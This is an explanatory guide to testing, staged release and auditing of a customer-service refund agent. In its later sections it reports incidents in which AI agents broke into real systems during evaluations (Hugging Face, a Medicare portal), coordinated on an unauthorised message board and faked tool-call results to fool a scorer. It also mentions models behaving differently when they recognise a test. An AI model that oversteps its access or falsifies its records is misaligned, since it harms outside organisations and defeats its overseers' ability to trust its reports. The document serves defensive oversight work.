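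The refund agent could hand a case to a clerk after three refusals. Before it does, the payment service should withdraw the agent's permission to pay on that order, so that the agent and the clerk can't both send the money. The clerk then needs to know what the agent has paid, what it has promised the customer and whether any payment is still pending.

She also needs to know how to do the job. Mitchell and colleagues describe an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who only monitor a system lose track of the situation and struggle when they suddenly have to act. The retailer could send a few ordinary cases each week straight to the clerks, who would handle them from the first message without seeing the agent's proposal.

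## Testing the agent and its controls

A retailer has to test a refund agent's task performance, its compliance with policy and the controls on it separately. For example, a tester might play a customer who has a broken $60 kettle and demands $250. The agent keeps to the policy whether it pays her $60 or nothing, but it does its task only if it pays the $60. Neither result is evidence that the payment service would have refused a $250 refund, because the agent never requested one.

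*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business software, separates the first two. It includes 165 tasks that each prohibit at least one action. In 2,640 trials of those tasks, agents respected every prohibition 91.2% of the time but met all of a task's requirements only 66.8% of the time. In another 24.4% of trials, they broke no prohibition but got something else wrong. A tester needs both figures to distinguish violations from other failures and to avoid greatly overestimating how useful the agents are.

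Checking compliance also requires examining all the steps an agent takes. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) test customer-service agents by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct result. They acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it returns an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. *PROBE* (2026) trains a second model to interact with the agent and provoke violations of this kind, which can occur even when the task succeeds. A language model judges the results, and the second model partly learned to exploit that judge, so a person should confirm any violation found this way.

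### From simulation to full release

A new agent can go through five stages, each closer to real use.

| Stage | Cases | Refunds | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented | Fake | What real customers do |
| Replay | Past cases | Fake | How customers would have answered the agent |
| Shadow running | Live cases that clerks handle | Fake | How customers would have answered the agent |
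| Limited release | A small random share | Real, with low limits | Rare failures |
| Full release | All | Real | Whatever nobody monitors |

For the simulation, the retailer can copy τ-bench's design. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see, and the orders and payments are fake. Some conversations should be as long as the longest real ones, since Yue drew the wrong conclusion from a test inbox that was too small. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also recommends injecting faults, renaming data fields and rewording requests. One useful fault is a payment that goes through but returns an error, because an agent that simply retries will pay twice.

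Testers should also attack the agent. The testing company Scale AI starts by listing about 15 categories of harm, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each, according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. It then tries automated prompts, followed by human testers who role-play. In one project for a professional services firm, the human testers got agents to break their rules 68% of the time. This figure covers a single client and comes from Scale AI, which sells such tests, but it suggests that a retailer shouldn't rely on testers who act as polite customers.

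An agent can fail a test because the policy is ambiguous. If the policy allows returns within 30 days but doesn't specify whether the period starts with the order or the delivery, two reasonable agents could decide the same case differently. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) is about confusing ambiguous policies with agents' mistakes. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times and examined every task that the model rarely or never completed, to check whether the instructions were unclear.

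Replay uses real complaints, which are more unusual than invented ones. But the customer's later messages were replies to a clerk, so once the agent asks a different question, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. Replay therefore works best for single decisions, such as whether a claim qualified for a refund. The harness must also hide the clerk's decision, and any notes written after it, from the agent.

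In shadow running, the agent handles live cases alongside the clerks, but its replies and payments are not sent. The retailer should ensure this by withholding the payment and email credentials, because the agent might not follow an instruction not to pay. Staff then review the cases where the agent and the clerk disagree. They should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

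A limited release might give the agent 5% of customers, chosen at random so that it doesn't get only the easy cases. That is about 100 cases and 40 refunds a day. Cutting the hourly refund limit in proportion, from $5,000 to $250, would make it too low, because five ordinary $60 refunds in an hour would exceed it. A limit of $1,000 allows for busy hours and caps the worst daily loss at $24,000, compared with $120,000 at full release. Before starting, the owner should write down which results would justify giving the agent more customers and which would justify returning every case to the clerks.

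### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent violates the policy with probability p in each case. The chance of at least one violation in n independent cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 1,000, that chance reaches 95% when n is 2,995. So if the agent completes about 3,000 independent runs without a violation, the retailer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other sample sizes with no violations, dividing three by the number of runs closely approximates the 95% upper limit on the rate.

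At 2,000 cases a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 still means two violations a day. The retailer may accept that if each violation is an unjustified refund of at most $200, for a loss of up to $400 a day, but not if each sends a customer's records to a stranger. To claim fewer than one violation in a 30-day month, or 1 in 60,000 cases, the retailer would need about 180,000 runs without a violation, as many cases as the agent handles in 90 days.

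Requiring zero violations in 3,000 runs will also reject many acceptable agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing. The retailer can decide in advance to allow one violation, but then it needs about 4,700 runs to support the same claim. It shouldn't respond to a violation by adding runs until the results look good.

If an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions in response to a violation, the count of clean runs starts again. The earlier runs came from an agent with different instructions, and the new wording may have changed its behaviour in cases that used to go well.

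The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Running 30 scripts 100 times each produces 3,000 runs but covers only 30 situations. Such a test could miss a flaw that appears only when a customer writes in Spanish.

Testing dangerous cases more heavily makes better use of the runs. Suppose 80 of the 2,000 daily customers press the agent for more than the policy allows, and that it violates the policy only with them. A sample of 3,000 ordinary cases would include about 120 such customers. If none of them succeeded, the violation rate among such customers could still be as high as 2.5%, or two violations a day. If all 3,000 test customers pressed the agent and none succeeded, the retailer could claim fewer than one violation every 12 days. This works only if the retailer has correctly guessed which cases are dangerous, so some runs should still be ordinary cases.

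Someone also has to decide whether each run was free of violations. Software can compare a refund with the limits, but a clerk may need two minutes to judge whether a claim deserved payment. At that rate, checking 3,000 runs would take 100 hours. A language model could check them faster, but its mistakes would affect the result. If it misses a tenth of violations, a report of no violations is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

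### Getting it right every time

Benchmarks often report how many tasks an agent completes on a single attempt, which hides how its results vary from one attempt to the next. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

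C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For example, an agent that handles a kettle case correctly in three of four trials scores 0.75 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. For k = 4 it scores zero.

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out the one good answer. It would be misleading for the refund agent, because three correct refunds don't make up for a fourth sent to the wrong customer. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance benchmarks automatically, reports both measures. It also finds that agents succeed less often when the tools are more complex, which is a reason to keep the refund tool simple.

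Several groups have used τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, to test ways of keeping agents to a policy. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) adds a second model that reads the conversation and the policy, checks the agent's proposed actions and explains how to fix any problem. *PolicyGuide* (2026) guides the agent through the whole workflow. The PolicyGuide paper compares both with ToolGuard, which checks individual tool calls, and with a plain agent. The results below are for GPT 5.4 on 50 airline tasks, with four trials per task.

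| System | Average success on one trial | Success on all four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 64.0% | 46% |
| ToolGuard | 57.5% | 52% |
| PolicyGuard | 71.0% | 58% |
| PolicyGuide | 77.5% | 62% |

If every task were equally hard, an agent that succeeded in 64% of trials would succeed in all four trials of a task about 17% of the time. The plain agent did so on 46% of tasks, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A deployer can therefore find out which kinds of case the agent handles badly and send them to clerks.

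ToolGuard lowered the average but raised the share of tasks that succeeded every time. Judged by average success alone, it would look harmful.

PolicyGuide succeeded on all four trials in only two more of the 50 airline tasks than PolicyGuard, too few to choose between them. Its lead is more convincing when its developers combine the airline results with those for retail and telecom. Kang and colleagues also tried PolicyGuard with two other models, and it raised success on all four trials by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with the best of these systems, GPT 5.4 failed at least one trial in 38% of the airline tasks.

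Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over two years, on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved much less than average success. Their measure of reliability combines consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% of the time would still score well.

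They score safety separately, as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of cases scores 0.99, the same as one that commits serious violations (severity 1) in 1% of cases. Because the score can hide this difference, the retailer should look separately at frequency and severity, both of which the researchers measure.

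### Failures too rare to find

Testing cannot practically confirm that a failure is extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, considers a flight system whose chance of failing in a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion. On average, such a system would run for ten billion hours before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure. Makers of automated vehicles face the same problem with test mileage.

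Fixing each fault and testing again does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once they removed the 23rd bug, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

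The refund agent has two advantages over a flight system when it comes to testing. It handles 2,000 cases a day rather than ten inputs a second, and the retailer can test many copies at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program could meet their standard after 1.3 years of testing if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and they acknowledge that the problem is harder if the rate changes. The agent's rate could change overnight if a customer finds a message that produces an unjustified refund and posts it online for thousands of others to copy.

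The retailer also can't multiply the failure rates from two tests unless the failures are unrelated. Suppose the agent requests a forbidden refund in 1 case in 1,000, and the payment service misses 1 forbidden refund in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, one forbidden refund gets through per million cases on average. But an oddly formatted amount might confuse both programs, so forbidden refunds could get through more often. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to claims based on separately written versions of a program, which may fail on the same inputs.

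So the retailer should remove the permission that would let the agent email the whole customer database to a stranger, or put a hard block on that action, rather than rely on tests of the agent to rule out such a disaster.

### Testing the controls directly

A well-behaved agent rarely triggers its controls, so the controls need tests that don't depend on the agent's behavior. For example, an engineer can use the agent's credential to send requests directly to the payment service. The agent may never send some of these requests, but an attacker or a later version of the agent might.

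| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refund of $200.00, then one of $200.01 | Pays the first, refuses the second |
| Two $180 refunds to one customer at the same instant | Pays only one |
| $180 to one customer at 23:50 and $180 more at 00:10 | Pays only the first, under a rolling daily limit |
| A negative amount, or a foreign currency | Refuses |
| Refund on another customer's order | Refuses |
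| Any refund while the policy engine is switched off | Refuses |
| Any refund with a revoked credential | Refuses |
| An ordinary $60 refund | Pays |

The last test is necessary because a payment service that refused everything would pass most of the others. Ordinary code usually gives the same answer each time, so most of these tests need only one run after each change. But the test of simultaneous refunds should run thousands of times, because a fault may appear only with particular timing.

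The engineer should check the card network's records, not just the payment service's reply, because the service could report a payment as refused after the money has left. She should also repeat the tests through the clerks' screen and the script that retries failed payments, in case either bypasses the limits.

To test the whole chain, she can replace the model with a short script that keeps requesting forbidden refunds. This shows whether the harness blocks and records each request and hands the case to a clerk after three refusals. She needs separate drills for stopping the agent.

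Passing all these tests doesn't guarantee that a later payment is acceptable. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* points out that an evaluation estimates risk but does not determine whether a particular action should go ahead.

### A test can cause real harm

An agent can act during a test, sometimes with its normal safeguards switched off, so a mistake in the set-up can affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed such a mistake on 30 July. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been asked to break into fictional companies and told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing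 company. Neither company had noticed, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure.

Anthropic first described this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. In September it revised that view and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It now thought the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and been reckless in pursuing their task. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended.

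Nobody had checked whether the test environment was isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The company now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to keep credentials outside the test environment. They must also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't complete its task as intended may look for a way outside the test. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the agent leaves the permitted area.

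The retailer could make a similar mistake with one wrong address in a settings file. If the address pointed to the live payment service instead of the fake one, a test of 3,000 cases might pay 1,200 real refunds worth $72,000. The hourly limit would reduce the loss, unless the testers had switched it off to see what the agent would do without it. Before each test, a script should try to reach the live payment service and mail server from the test machine, and the test should start only if both attempts fail. The live services should also reject the test credentials, so that a wrong address alone does no harm.

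A deployer can turn an incident into a new test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the most serious case and found that Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models behaved harmfully in about 30% of runs. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated.

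Anthropic also tested its monitors against the original incidents. Its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The retailer could likewise replay its worst cases against every control, including controls unrelated to the original failure.

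### When to test again

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that produced them. After any material change, the agent needs to be tested again, though not always with the full set of tests.

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model or changes its settings | All task and policy tests |
| Instructions | New wording on damaged goods | All policy tests, and the tasks affected |
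| Tools | The order lookup returns dates in a new format | Tasks and policy rules that use the tool, with faults injected |
| Limits | The maximum refund rises from $200 to $300 | Controls at the new limit, and customers who press for more |
| Memory | The harness compacts conversations earlier | Long cases |
| Controls | An engineer updates the payment service | All control tests |

Small changes can also make an agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a database returning its columns in a different order. Some dangerous changes happen outside the retailer's systems, such as a new kind of fraud or a product recall that brings in unusual claims. Regular tests on recent cases can catch these even if nobody has changed the agent. Algorithmic trading has its own rules on retesting.

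Repeating every test for every change may be too slow for software that changes each week. Medical regulation offers a way to handle this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of AI-enabled medical software submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the product. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that looks for fractures in X-rays could retrain it on images from more hospitals and release the new version if it passed the agreed tests. Using the software to look for tumours would normally need a new application.

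The refund agent's owner could approve a similar plan. It might let engineers reword the agent's replies or fix a tool without asking her, provided the new version passes 3,000 policy runs and every control test, then serves 5% of customers for a week. The plan would specify who can restore the old version and which results would require doing so. Raising the $200 limit or letting the agent issue gift vouchers would still need her approval.

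The comparison has two weak points. The FDA is an outside authority that can reject a plan, while the retailer would be approving its own and might accept tests that are too easy. A medical software maker also knows what it is about to change, whereas a retailer that rents a model may learn only that a new version exists. The retailer's plan can set the tests a new model must pass, but can't describe the change. The harness should therefore check the model's version before each session and send cases to the clerks if the retailer hasn't tested that version.

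## Keeping records and auditing them

A customer complains in September that the refund agent promised her $180 in August and never paid. The head of customer service has to find out what the agent requested, whether the payment service refused it and whether any money reached the card. To do that, she needs a record from August that neither the agent nor its engineers could have altered since. Running the case again won't help, because the agent might act differently.

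### What to record

The payment service should write an entry for every refund the agent requests, including those the service refuses. The entry for a refund on a broken $180 coffee grinder might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 August, 15:02:11, by the payment service's clock |
| Agent and version | Refund agent, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Person represented | Customer 5512, identified from her login |
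| Inputs | Order record, customer's message, photograph, refunds so far that day |
| Proposed action | Refund $180 to the original card |
| Policy version | 14 |
| Verdict | Needs approval, because refunds on the order would exceed $120 |
| Approval | Clerk 7, at 15:09, with a copy of what she saw |
| Effect | Card network confirmed the payment at 15:10 |

Each record needs separate fields for the proposed action, the verdict and the effect because they can differ. An auditor who saw only payments would miss four earlier attempts to refund $250. If only verdicts were logged, an approved refund would be counted as paid even if the card network had rejected it.

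The service should log the request and the verdict before it pays, then add the effect. Someone has to look up the payment for any entry that lacks an effect. If the service can't write to the log, it should refuse to pay. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to hide a payment could disable the log first.

The inputs must include the customer's total for the day as it stood at that moment, since the live database will have changed by the time an auditor repeats the policy check.

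### Storage that the agent can't alter

The log belongs on a separate system where the payment service can add entries but neither it nor the agent can change existing ones. The agent's engineers shouldn't administer that system, because an audit may concern their mistakes.

A technique called hash chaining makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long in the widely used SHA-256 version. Changing one digit of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same fingerprint. In a chained log, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

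hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two texts. If someone changes $180 to $80 in entry 500, the stored h₅₀₀ no longer matches the entry. Correcting h₅₀₀ would break the match at entry 501, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards. To catch this, the log should send its latest fingerprint every hour to an outsider, such as the auditor. The only entries a forger could then rewrite undetected are those added since the last message, about 33 refunds on average.

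*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* traces such logs to compromise recording, the old security principle that if a system can't prevent a break-in, it should at least record it reliably. Tamper detection worked as designed in the paper's prototype, but the paper leaves a full test with a live agent to future work.

A false entry in a chained log still gets a valid fingerprint, and a payment that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. To find missing payments, the retailer has to compare its log with someone else's records, in this case the card network's.

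### Why an agent's own account is not evidence

An agent asked to explain its actions may invent its reasons, as Shavit and colleagues warned. A transcript is better evidence because the harness writes it as the agent works. But an agent that gains control of the machine running the harness may be able to falsify the transcript.

That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been coordinating on a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI later let three outside investigators examine the incident, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

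Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the result is "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

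The agents falsified evidence to fool an automated scorer, not the investigators. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but no such check existed, according to Newton (2026) in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent will leave its records alone just because it has no obvious reason to change them.

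The refund agent can't fake its transcript this way as long as it can only look up orders, write messages and request refunds. A general assistant like Yue's is more worrying because it can run commands on the machine that holds its log.

The agent's own words can still guide an audit. Wijk and colleagues relied on the models' recorded reasoning to work out why the agents joined the attack. An auditor can use such text to decide where to look, then check what happened against records from outside the agent.

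### An audit, step by step

An auditor first defines the audit's scope. The retailer's auditor might ask whether every refund in September followed the policy in force on the day it was made, and whether the log matches the money paid. She should also list what she won't examine, because people tend to treat a clean audit as a general endorsement. Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour but can't settle whether OpenAI managed the risk well.

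The auditor should also get the list of payments straight from the card network, read the log and the old policies herself, and interview clerks without their manager present. The team that runs the agent shouldn't choose which cases she sees. OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. On their third visit, they received 1,196 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report as the data improved.

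She then draws a random sample of refunds and judges whether each customer's claim deserved payment. Software can check all of the month's refunds against the three limits, since that requires no judgment.

The auditor next tests the controls. She can repeat some of the engineer's tests of the payment service, recalculate the hash chain up to a fingerprint she received earlier, and run one day's requests through the policy version on record. She should also check whether clerks were on duty when the log shows them approving refunds. If staff switched off a control during a busy week, it failed that week, even if it works when she tests it.

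A finding should identify what happened, which rule it broke, why it happened and how much harm it did. For example, the payment service might have refunded a $60 kettle twice, although the policy caps refunds at the price of the order. The cause was a retry script that skipped the check. A search of the whole month finds 11 more double refunds of $60, bringing the loss to $720. Without identifying the cause and searching the whole month, the retailer would recover only $60 and leave the script running.

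The owner then has a deadline to fix the fault, and the auditor tests the fix. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an earlier repair that was too narrow. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. The responders took the server offline, made several security changes and restarted the hacking evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board, and the breach followed three days later. The incident response leaders hadn't realised that agents were communicating with one another, so nobody had fixed that.

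### How many refunds to check

The refund agent pays about 24,000 refunds in a 30-day month. If 1% are wrong, that is 240 refunds, worth $14,400 at the average of $60. The chance that a random sample of n refunds contains at least one wrong refund is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same formula that gives the number of clean test runs.

| Refunds checked | Finds an error if 1% are wrong | Finds an error if 0.1% are wrong | Time at two minutes each |
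|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 6% | 2 hours |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 10 hours |
| 24,000 | 100% | 100% | 800 hours |

A clean sample of 60 is weak evidence because it would occur more often than not even if 240 of the month's refunds were wrong. A clean sample of 300 makes an error rate of 1% unlikely, but it could easily occur with a rate of 0.1%.

The error rate is also uncertain when the auditor does find errors. If she finds three wrong refunds among 300, her best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The retailer may have lost between $3,000 and $42,000 that month. If that range is too wide to act on, she needs a larger sample.

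Random samples are poor at finding a few related frauds. If one person obtained ten bad refunds in the month, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them only 12% of the time. Software that searches all 24,000 refunds for repeated cards, addresses or photographs has a better chance. The auditor can also check more of the large refunds, but she shouldn't apply the error rate among those to the month's other refunds.

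She should draw the sample from the card network's list, not from the retailer's log. With a sample from the log, she could confirm that logged refunds took place, but she would miss any payment that nobody logged. Wijk and colleagues did something similar when they took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. Even if they had traced all 100, up to 3% of the total might have come from other agents, so a sample of that size can't support a much stronger claim.

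A language model could read all 24,000 cases. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol this way, spending roughly $400,000 in usage credits over six days, and thought the investigation would have been infeasible without it. But the model made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The retailer could reduce these problems by using another provider's model to flag suspicious refunds and having clerks judge a random sample of the rest.

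### How long a fault can go unnoticed

A month-end audit may come weeks after the damage. Two OpenAI incidents from 2026 show how long detection can take, even at a company with a large security staff. The second began when an agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal refused it some of the data.

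| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI traced it to its agents | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had warnings but misjudged them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. Someone also had to recognise what the alerts meant and have the authority to end the evaluation, so better logging alone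 wouldn't have helped.

Hugging Face and OpenAI identified who was responsible for the break-in by comparing records they had kept separately. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

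The Medicare access went unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI found it in a review of past model activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent did obtain other information, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

Another 30 days passed before OpenAI told the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in parliament to give a day-by-day account of further delays. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.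 The agency hadn't detected the access itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government would investigate why.

OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said this allowed the company to report another improper access, to the state government of New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That is much faster than 84 days, but it is a single case and the company's own account.

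If 1% of the refund agent's refunds are wrong, the retailer loses about $480 a day. A fault that went unnoticed for 54 days would cost $25,920, and if staff then took another 30 days to act, the total would be $40,320.

The retailer can find such a fault sooner without doing more work. A clerk could check ten refunds a day instead of 300 at the end of the month. If 1% of refunds are wrong, she would find the first wrong one after about ten days on average.

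### How long to keep records

OpenAI could find a June intrusion in August only because it still had the records. Investigators of an Alaska Airlines accident in January 2024 had no cockpit voice recording of it. A panel blew out of the jet soon after take-off, and the pilots landed safely. The recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power before it recorded over the accident. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours.

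Airliners also carry a flight data recorder, which takes readings from the aircraft's sensors and controls, so investigators don't have to rely on the pilots' memories. Both recorders sit in casings built to survive impact and fire. The retailer's log likewise needs a source other than the agent and storage that survives whatever goes wrong with the agent. Someone should also be able to suspend deletion as soon as an incident begins, which the Alaska crew didn't do.

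Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

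The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but six months is still a sensible minimum for keeping its logs, and is more than twice the 84 days in the Medicare case. The Act gives less guidance on what the logs should contain. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It also doesn't require hash chaining or separate storage, so a company could meet the article's requirement for automatic recording with a log that its engineers can freely edit.

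The longer the retailer keeps records, the more customer data a thief could find in one place. Six months of the refund agent's work is about 360,000 cases, with home addresses, photographs and whatever people mention about their health or finances when they complain. The retailer can keep amounts, verdicts and approvals for several years but delete messages and photographs after six months, unless a dispute is open. It should also log who reads the records.

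Deleting a message would normally break the hash chain. The retailer can avoid this by storing messages elsewhere and chaining only a fingerprint of each one. Before taking the fingerprint, it should add a long random string to the message. Otherwise, someone could guess a short text, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess by comparing fingerprints. Once the retailer deletes both the message and the string, the fingerprint reveals nothing useful and the chain still works.

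Limits on disclosure can also make people more willing to accept recording. US law bars accident investigators from publicly releasing cockpit audio, though they may publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

### Who does the audit, and on what terms

In an internal audit, the auditors are employees who don't run the agent. They know the systems and can check them every week, but they answer to the same chief executive as the people they examine. In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm and the two agree on the scope. In a regulatory audit, a public authority uses legal powers to demand records, even if the organisation objects to the audit. For example, the Australian National Audit Office audited the health department's use of an AI model to detect possible fraud by healthcare providers.

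The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit any of these neatly. The investigators were unpaid outsiders with no legal powers. OpenAI set the scope and let them work on its premises for six days instead of the planned two. They read unredacted transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes this restriction to OpenAI. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of its scope and terms.

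Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Newton points out that OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily and wasn't obliged to publish so much detail. If companies expect strict terms, they may not invite outside researchers at all.

METR wants future investigators to have more access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants them to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, they might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The first four kinds of access seem necessary to explain why the agents behaved as they did, because transcripts from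 a single week aren't enough. Companies have real reasons to resist, since training methods are trade secrets and each extra person with access to a model is a security risk. But those are better arguments for vetting investigators and having them work on site than for letting the company decide what they publish.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to the terms and asked for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The reader wrote that if companies won't grant such access, lawmakers should consider forcing them to after a serious incident. The NTSB has the legal power to demand records. It lets the airline and the manufacturer help gather facts because they understand the aircraft, but it does the analysis itself and decides what to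 publish. A similar arrangement would address much of the concern about expertise, since OpenAI's engineers could still explain their systems without controlling the conclusions.

The other dispute is about who should pay the auditor. A company that pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one next year. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied auditors whom factories chose and paid to measure their pollution. These auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Other factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose work was checked with repeat measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The economists changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the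 improvement came from changing who paid.

Refusing a fee removes only part of an auditor's dependence on the company being audited. The METR and Redwood investigators used free credits from OpenAI for their analysis, and they need its permission to come back. The retailer can't arrange a central fund by itself, but it can have the auditor report to the board rather than to the head of customer service. It can also fix her fee in advance, appoint her for several years and let a second firm recheck some of her sample.

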